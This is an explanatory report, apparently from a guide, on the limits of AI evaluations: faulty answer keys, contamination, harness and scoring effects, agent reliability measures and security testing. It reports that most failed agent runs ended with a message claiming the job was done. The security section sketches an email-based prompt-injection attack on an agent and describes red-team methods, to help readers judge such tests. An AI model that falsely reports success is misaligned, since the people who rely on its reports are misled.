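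### How the makers choose the tasks

A confidence interval assumes that testers drew their cases at random from the cases they care about, which benchmark makers seldom do. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for at least some tasks. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from whatever dataset was readily available, and in a further 27.0%, some did.

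The choice of questions can skew the results. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark made from these questions provides little evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers. A confidence interval around the score wouldn't help, because it would apply only to a hypothetical population of similar competition questions. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

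### Errors in the answer key

SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. To pass, this repair must pass hidden tests that come from the project's original repair. Those tests were written to check the original repair, not to grade every possible one.

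In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

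The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description never requested. The tests for one task came from a repair of three separate bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

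OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the 500. The other 362 may include more, especially tasks with tests so lax that a wrong repair passes, which an audit of failures would mostly miss. If no model can pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the best models were already close to it.

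OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but retracted that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while teams of five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks are broken lies between these two results, and doesn't include any broken tasks that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Unsolvable tasks are only some of the broken ones, since a task with lax tests is broken but easy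 to pass.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, although at least 27% of its tasks were broken. They must therefore have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least 7% of the benchmark, and lax tests may help to explain why. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, so a reader who knows only that 30% of the tasks are broken can't tell whether to correct the score up or down.

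Mathematics has clearer right answers than programming, but the answer keys in its benchmarks are not much better. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a new version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

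| Benchmark | How the auditors chose what to examine | Faulty tasks found | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which o3 did not consistently solve | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | all 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

When most models disagree with a benchmark's answer key, the key may be wrong, but auditors still have to check each question. Berriche and colleagues looked for such disagreements in the cybersecurity benchmarks and had an automated checker look up 998 of the disputed questions. The key was wrong in 23.8% of them, but in 65.4% the key was right and the models were wrong.

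### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contained the test items or their answers. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score overstates how well it would handle new tasks. Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train models on public code and web pages, and many benchmark makers take their tasks from the same places.

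One way to detect contamination is to test whether a model can reproduce benchmark material from its training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and for the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash once produced both from the task ID alone.

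A model's written reasoning can also reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

A model's recall of test material proves that it has seen the material, but doesn't show how much this raised its score. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but gave no estimate of the gain. A model that recalls nothing when questioned may also have benefited. Testing models on new questions of the same type gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K than on the originals, and Bean and colleagues consider this a likely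 sign of contamination. The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

To prevent contamination, benchmark makers can keep their questions private. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to take its word that it didn't. A stricter safeguard is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. For its tests on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI compares the date of each solution with the end date of the models' training data. A solution that appeared after that date can't have been in the data.

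Even when a popular benchmark's questions stay secret, models gradually come to suit it if developers keep the techniques that improve their score and drop the others. Bean and colleagues treat this as contamination too.

### The test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games. A model receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026). In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass tasks to a model and handle its replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

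With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. The adapter produced the higher score and cost less to run, at $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum.

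Both scores are sound, but they measure different systems. A customer who uses OpenAI's memory features is buying something closer to the system that scored 99.9%. Someone comparing models from several companies needs the 62.7%, because the Standard harness runs every model the same way. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in an older model, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with those settings on, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

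More mundane details can have even larger effects. SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, limits each answer to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the scoring program found a few matching letters in the error messages. With the limit at 16, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cuts off each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break before its answer, and its score rose by 85.9 points when Berriche and colleagues stopped cutting off its replies.

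Published documentation often doesn't make clear which setup is correct. The paper for a third benchmark, CyberMetric, specifies some randomness in the model's choice of words, but the released program effectively uses none, and one model's scores under the two setups differ by 40 points. Across the eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone.

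A poor setup usually makes a model look weaker than it is. That hurts a vendor claiming that its model is accurate, but it can help a developer claiming that its model lacks a dangerous ability, as in safety cases that rest on missing capabilities. Taken at face value, the 0.3% on SecEval would suggest that GPT-5.4 knows almost nothing about cybersecurity. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability until someone has read the raw output and tried to get a better result.

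### Turning answers into marks

A program usually has to find the answer in the model's text and compare it with the key. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some tasks. Exact matching is simple and repeatable, but it also tests whether the model follows the required format. On RedSage-Bench, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning did. RedSage-Bench reports three metrics of this kind, and none is designated as official.

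Testers must also decide how to score unreadable replies. In one task from the benchmark CTI-Bench, the scoring program leaves them out of the total. The model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and so received 100%. It would have received 0.2% if the unreadable replies had counted as wrong. Neither figure is a good measure of its knowledge of cybersecurity, and it got 70.9% with clearer instructions and a better method for finding the answers in its replies. When models are asked to name attackers, testers must decide how much credit to give for related groups and for aliases, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear, which are two names for the same group of hackers. Models' scores varied by up to 70 points depending on this choice. If another model marks the answers, its mistakes also affect the score.

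Berriche and colleagues reran all eight benchmarks with a single set of rules for prompts, settings and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, all four models specialised for cybersecurity fell three to seven places, which matters to buyers who choose a specialised model from a ranking. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, but when they repeatedly resampled the questions, shifts of three places or more almost always kept the same direction. They don't claim that their rules are the only correct ones, and some of their choices are open to dispute.

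### Which results reach the reader

The erratic version of the invoice screener averages 97% on a benchmark of 100 invoices, but its score varies from pass to pass. If the vendor makes ten passes and reports only the best, it has an 89% chance of reporting at least 99% and a 39% chance of reporting 100%. The reported score would be genuine, but readers can't tell from it how many passes the vendor made, so they can't correct for the other nine unless the vendor discloses them.

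A developer can also try several prompts, harnesses, scoring rules or whole benchmarks and publish the most flattering combination. This can raise a score much more than lucky runs do, because a favourable setup raises the average itself. Even without any intent to mislead, the highest score tends to be repeated most. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. News outlets, including The Next Web by its own admission, then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. In a like-for-like comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

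The remedy is to set the procedure before anyone sees a result. In Epoch's tests on the Erdős problems, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A developer that wants to run its benchmark many times can announce the number of runs in advance and report all of them, which would also show how much the results vary.

### Audits can go wrong too

An auditor who doubts a benchmark's validity can alter its questions and watch the score. If the new wording means the same, the score should stay put, and if the alteration reverses the correct answer, the model's answer should change. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks with two small models and recorded everything that went wrong with their own software. They sorted the faults into five classes:

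- The alteration never reached the model. On two benchmarks, the program changed the answer labels in one file while the scoring program built its questions in another, so the "altered" questions were identical to the originals.
- The program could not read the answers. It understood only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong, so a change in the score could mean merely that the model had changed its phrasing.
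- The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules. One model scored 99% on a test of social bias, which looked like excellent fairness, but the program had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct one.
- The error bars came from a faulty calculation that ignored which altered question belonged to which original.
- The auditors' measure did not suit the benchmark. A fair model should give the same answer when a question swaps one social group for another, but the measure gave higher marks to models that changed their answers.

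Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring faults themselves while repairing something else. It made the model look completely insensitive to changes in wording. That result was plausible, and they caught the fault only because they inspected the underlying probabilities. They propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it, including a test for each repair that would fail if the fault came back. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have earned the top grade, because the researchers had not yet fully implemented the checks. The study is small, with 200 questions per benchmark, and cannot show how common these faults are elsewhere. It does give readers a reason to ask an auditor for a log of errors found during the audit, and to be a little suspicious if the log lists none.

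### What a score can establish

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this criticism. A benchmark is cheap to run, anyone with access can repeat it, and it gives every model the same tasks. Benchmarks may be most useful for comparing models, which is possible even if the absolute scores are wrong. For example, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests all models in the same setup so that the comparison is fair.

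Errors in a benchmark can lower scores without greatly changing how models rank. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. When the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses the same mark, so much of the effect cancels out when models are compared.

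A benchmark can rank models wrongly when a fault affects some of them more than others, even if all are tested with the same setup. RedSage-Bench cut off every model's reply at the first line break, which ruined Qwen3.6's score because of how that model formats its replies. Contamination also varies between models because each developer has its own training data. Before trusting a ranking, a reader therefore needs to know how many of each model's replies the scoring program could not read, and whether anyone has checked the models for contamination.

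Comparisons also become less informative as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high *saturation*, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. A one-point lead on such a benchmark may reflect the prompt, a few bad questions or chance.

When the answer key is sound and the model has not seen the questions, a high score establishes that the tested version, in the tested setup, can do tasks of that kind. Estimating a failure rate for a customer's own work also requires an assumption linking the benchmark to that work, and ideally some results from use. A customer can get more relevant evidence by building a private benchmark from its own records. A company with 1,000 past invoices and verified answers could run every new version of its screener on them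 overnight to check whether an update had made the program worse at invoices it used to get right.

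## Repeated and disturbed runs as evidence of reliability

The steady and erratic versions of the invoice screener score about the same on a single benchmark run, so telling them apart takes repeated runs. Repeated runs matter even more for *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as databases and web browsers, often without a person approving each step.

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 90%, but on a randomly chosen task the steady agent has a 90% chance of succeeding five times in a row and the erratic agent only a 59% chance (0.9⁵). A buyer could find out which tasks the steady agent fails and give those to a person, but couldn't do the same with the erratic agent because it might fail on any task.

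### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers use two measures for repeated tries. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Testers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task, then average each over all tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to programming tests and pass^k to τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a customer service simulation.

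The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Over five tries, the erratic agent scores 99.999% on pass@5 and 59% on pass^5, while the steady agent scores 90% on both. pass@k is the better measure when someone can pick out the successful try, as a programmer can by running tests on each attempt. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for work on business software, omits pass@k because repeated retries don't match the intended use. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a high pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after more training.

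Testers have to estimate p, and with few runs the estimate depends heavily on the formula. Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) puts its pass^8 at 2.2%, because just one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those runs contains only successes. Raising the observed 80% to the eighth power gives 17%, but this simpler method overestimates on average. *AgentWorld*'s method is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but for one task with ten runs it can only produce 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. *AgentWorld* presents the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is much more precise than ten runs can justify.

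### Recent measurements

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to a program, and ran each task 20 times. Their software checks the agent's work mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. A polite reply doesn't help an agent that has refunded the wrong order. The results for five of the models were:

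| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

The average scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate statistically, but Claude Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it solved every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average score and second by tasks solved every time. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved only 68 of them reliably.

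Kimi-K3 would be a good choice for a user who can retry until the work is right, but only if that user can recognise a failure. Across 12 models, 85% of the failed runs ended with a message that marked the job as done and asked no further question. In 81% the agent had also changed a record. A user who retried until the agent reported success would often stop at a failed run.

The published pass^20 figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 may not be comparable, because they seem to come from different formulas. Li, Ko and colleagues describe the simpler formula, which gives partial credit for a task solved in 19 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4's pass^20 of 30.6% is therefore higher than the share of tasks it solved every time, which is 25.2%. But Claude Opus 5's 47.5% is exactly the share of tasks it solved every time, 241 out of 507. The counts in the table avoid this problem.

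A demand for 20 successes in a row also magnifies any fault in the test itself. If the test spoils 1% of runs at random, a perfect agent will get a clean 20 on only about 82% of tasks. In this test another model played the customer, and an automated audit flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages for claims with no basis or for contradictions. Human reviewers confirmed about half of the flags they checked. The rate was 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5, so the simulated customer may account for part of the gap between them. (It may also have invented more because GPT-5.4 asked for things it hadn't been given.)

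Testers must also decide how to count runs that crash. Li, Ko and colleagues count technical errors as failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs that failed because of the infrastructure, to measure the agent alone. This suits a claim about the model but not one about the service, since outages affect customers too. The paper also treats the absence of tool calls as one sign of an infrastructure failure, though this could sometimes be the agent's fault. A report that excludes runs should therefore state how many and why.

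A model may be consistent on one kind of task and erratic on another. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only 13%, about 70% lower. On the business tasks, the share it solved in all 20 runs was only about a fifth below its average. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a much lower average than GPT-6 Astra on *FinancialAuditBench* (28%) but a higher pass^8 (18%). Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both measures, with 69% and 44%.

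The consistency of a model's results can also depend on the interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) measured how well results repeated in the chat interface and through the API, the connection that programmers use. On the language benchmark WinoGrande, GPT-5.4's repeat reliability was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chat interface. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 92.5% and 91.3%. Most testers use the API because it is easy to automate, so their repeated runs may overstate the consistency that some chatbot users get.

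### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will meet or what its operating conditions are. They instead propose measuring four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means that failures have limited consequences. They base these on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

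*Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The main measure is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and testers average this over all tasks. With five runs per task, five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets full marks, whereas its pass^k would be zero. The measure is meant to be separate from ability, so a buyer has to read it next to the accuracy. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent slightly. One that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but in five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because some of its results will look consistent by luck.

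Testers measure *robustness* by dividing the agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users phrase their requests differently, prompt robustness is 0.75. This dimension covers accidental disturbances but not deliberate attacks.

*Predictability* is an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. One measure is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success. Testers sort tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence, compare average confidence with the success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and solves 60% of them scores 0.7.

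A claim such as "the system refers doubtful cases to a person" needs evidence of *discrimination* as well as good calibration. A system discriminates well if it tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the invoice screener reports 97% confidence in every verdict and is right 97% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't tell from its confidence which invoices to check.

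For *safety*, a judge model looks for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rates the most serious one in each task as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can hide them too. An agent that committed a high-severity violation in one task in a hundred, and no violations in the others, would score 0.99.

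### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and they used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and has to follow the airline's rules while it changes bookings or issues refunds.

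Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, but results still varied for reasons such as rounding in the hardware and changes in server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and tools, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

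The original airline part of τ-bench had 50 tasks. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the experiment used only the other 26. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one and found that accuracy was much higher on the corrected set. Among the reliability measures, calibration improved most. An agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key will look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve, probably because an agent can get the same result on every run even when the answer key is wrong.

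The developers of the successor benchmark put more work into the tasks. According to *τ²-Bench* (2025), reviewers ran simulations of each task and refined the instructions based on what they saw. But *Veritas* (2026) still found τ²-bench tasks on which the official checker doesn't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. An idle agent would earn a perfect pass^k on such a task.

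### What the experiment found

Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the outcome is right.

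Calibration was better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On τ-bench, however, every agent was still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, though modestly. Most models' confidence on τ-bench was no better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they had solved from those they had failed. On GAIA, this ability, called discrimination, had not improved and was worse in some of the latest models. A vendor can therefore report a real improvement in calibration even though its agent's confidence is still a poor guide to which answers need checking.

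Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. This is encouraging, but with only 26 tasks the test could easily miss a serious fault that appears once in several hundred conversations.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but surprisingly, some lost a lot of accuracy when the instructions were merely reworded, particularly on GAIA. In the test of failing tools, the program injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. If the experiment ran that way, the agent encountered a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a near-perfect score is poor evidence that it can handle an outage.

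The rewording test could also understate an agent's reliability, because some rewordings may change what the instruction means. In one of the paper's own examples, an airline customer's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which no longer specifies that the bags are checked. The main results used a milder level of rewording than this example, but the only automatic filter the paper describes removed very short rewordings and did not check meaning. An auditor should ask to see a sample of the reworded instructions.

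Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran inside only one agent program per benchmark, so another program could give different results. A model judged the violations and their severity, and it can make mistakes. Turning off the randomness may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

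### Would a better model make these measures unnecessary?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can foresee their failures, so developers can't assume that reliability will follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that it would follow at 100% accuracy. An agent that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they argue that current models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

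The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 support this reply, since the two had nearly equal averages but differed in consistency. The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises, because agents with the same average can then differ less in consistency. At an average of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. At 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%. But a company may need far more than five successes in a row, and an agent with an average of 99% could have a pass^100 anywhere from 37% to 99%.

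Consistency isn't always desirable either. A program that helps people brainstorm would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and an agent that can try another route may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users drop or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose. This makes sense when a buyer chooses the weights before testing, but a vendor who chooses them afterwards can raise its own score.

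### How reliable is reliable enough?

The success rate an agent needs depends partly on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but is unacceptable if it issues refunds on its own.

Changing the required success rate can greatly change a claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a model's ability by its *time horizon*. The 50% horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models succeed less often on longer tasks.

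Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. The odds are even at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 80% horizon is one hour. For a customer who needs 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, the horizon is less than two and a half minutes. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, and a reader who sees "four-hour tasks" without the success rate may expect far too much.

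A time horizon is an average over many tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours might solve the same half of four-hour tasks on every run, or it might solve every such task on half of its runs. To tell which, a buyer would need results from repeated runs on each task.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and add runs where results vary or mistakes would be serious. It keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. For an agent that issues refunds, the tester might set one minimum for the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs and another for the share of refunds with the correct amount. An agent that missed the refund minimum would fail the test, even if its confidence ratings were accurate.

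## Security tests and attack success rates

Reliability tests expose a system to problems that arise without malicious intent, such as an oddly worded customer request or a tool that stops responding. In a security test, people deliberately try to make the system fail, and they change their approach when one doesn't work. A vendor that calls its product "security tested" may mean any of three different exercises.

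### Penetration tests, red teaming and stored prompts

NIST, the American standards institute, describes four phases of a penetration test in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). The testers first agree on rules and goals with the organisation's management. They then gather information and look for possible weaknesses, partly with automated scanners. In the attack phase they try to exploit what they found, and they report throughout. Scanners show only that a weakness may exist and raise many false alarms, so testers need the attack phase to confirm the weakness. Most testers also look for weaknesses they can combine to get further than any one would allow.

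Penetration testers examining the invoice screener would attack the login page, the form where clients upload invoices and the database that holds the verdicts. They could do this without showing the model any invoices. Their report might support the claim that two testers without a password failed to reach the client's records in ten days, but it would be no evidence about whether the screener would approve a carefully forged invoice.

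*Red teaming* of the model's behaviour tests attacks like the forged invoice. Testers write inputs, read the outputs and adjust their next attempt. If they get a forgery approved, they have shown that this kind of forgery works. If they don't, the vendor can claim that four fraud specialists tried for two weeks and failed, but the test provides no evidence about attacks that use stolen passwords.

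In the third exercise, a program sends the system a stored list of attack prompts, such as the 520 in AdvBench, and counts how many succeed. This test is easy to run and repeat, and it can show that a new version resists more of the listed attacks than the old one did. But no one adjusts the attacks during the test in response to what the system does.

| Test | What the testers examine | What a success shows | What a clean result supports |
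|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Software, network and accounts around the model | There is a way into the system | These testers found no way in, within the agreed scope and time |
| Red teaming of behaviour | The model's responses, with or without its safeguards | Some input causes the failure | These people found no such input with the time and access they had |
| Stored attack prompts | Responses to a fixed list | At least one listed attack works | The listed attacks failed against this version |

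A penetration test and a red-team exercise can both find no problems with an AI agent and still miss an attack that involves both the model and the systems it can access. For example, if an agent reads a company's email and can open its files, a misleading email might lead to a stolen document. Both tests could miss this if the penetration testers left the model out of their scope and the red team worked on a copy of the agent with no real files attached. A buyer should therefore ask whether anyone tested the whole attack, from the email to the theft of the document.

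### The conditions of the test

Organisations often restrict penetration testers for good reasons, but real attackers ignore these restrictions. According to NIST, organisations may forbid particular tools, allow testing only at certain times, or have testers stop before an action that would cause damage. If a vendor excluded its payment system because an outage would be too costly, a clean report doesn't cover that system.

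The length of a security test matters as much as its scope. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of finding an existing weakness on each working day. A five-day test will miss it 77% of the time, and a sixty-day test about 5% of the time. After release, if a hundred independent attackers of the same ability looked for the weakness, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would find it in a single day. Even a long test can involve much less effort than attackers put into a popular product.

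*Access* is what the testers can see and use. NIST distinguishes an outsider test, in which the testers receive little more than their targets' network addresses, from an insider test, in which they start behind the firewall with the permissions of an employee or administrator. In tests of a model, access can range from the chat window to the model's internal workings. An attack that succeeds with full access may be impossible for an outsider, so the failure of testers' attacks through the chat window doesn't prove that an insider would fail too.

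Safeguards also affect the result. If a red team gets a harmful answer from a model with its filters switched off, the filters might have blocked that answer in the finished product. A clean result with the filters on applies only to customers who keep them on. Testers may also have privileges that attackers lack. A vendor that suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests will usually exempt its testers, so their success rate after hundreds of requests may overstate the danger.

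A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do, and which of these conditions are realistic. NIST advises testers to reproduce both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones, including malicious acts by administrators. The British government's manual on *Penetration testing* (2016) adds exploratory testing for weaknesses that more advanced attackers could exploit. If a report has no threat model, the test it describes may be careful but simulate an attacker the customer will never face.

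### Found and unfound weaknesses

When testers can reproduce a weakness, they have proved that it exists, even if their methods were unrepresentative and many tests elsewhere found nothing. A clean report shows only that its testers did not find a weakness under the conditions they tested.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) shows how much the results of a security test depend on the tester. Ten professionals and seven AI agents tested the same university network, which had about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, reported nine valid weaknesses and ranked second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Existing agents such as Codex and CyAgent did worse than most of the professionals. A client who hired only one of these testers could have received a much better or worse impression of the network, depending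 on the tester.

The quality of a security test also depends on the testers' specialist knowledge. Turner, of the technology news site DIGIT, reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that testers without experience of industrial equipment can overlook weaknesses specific to it. Similarly, a firm with an excellent record in testing websites may know little about attacking a language model.

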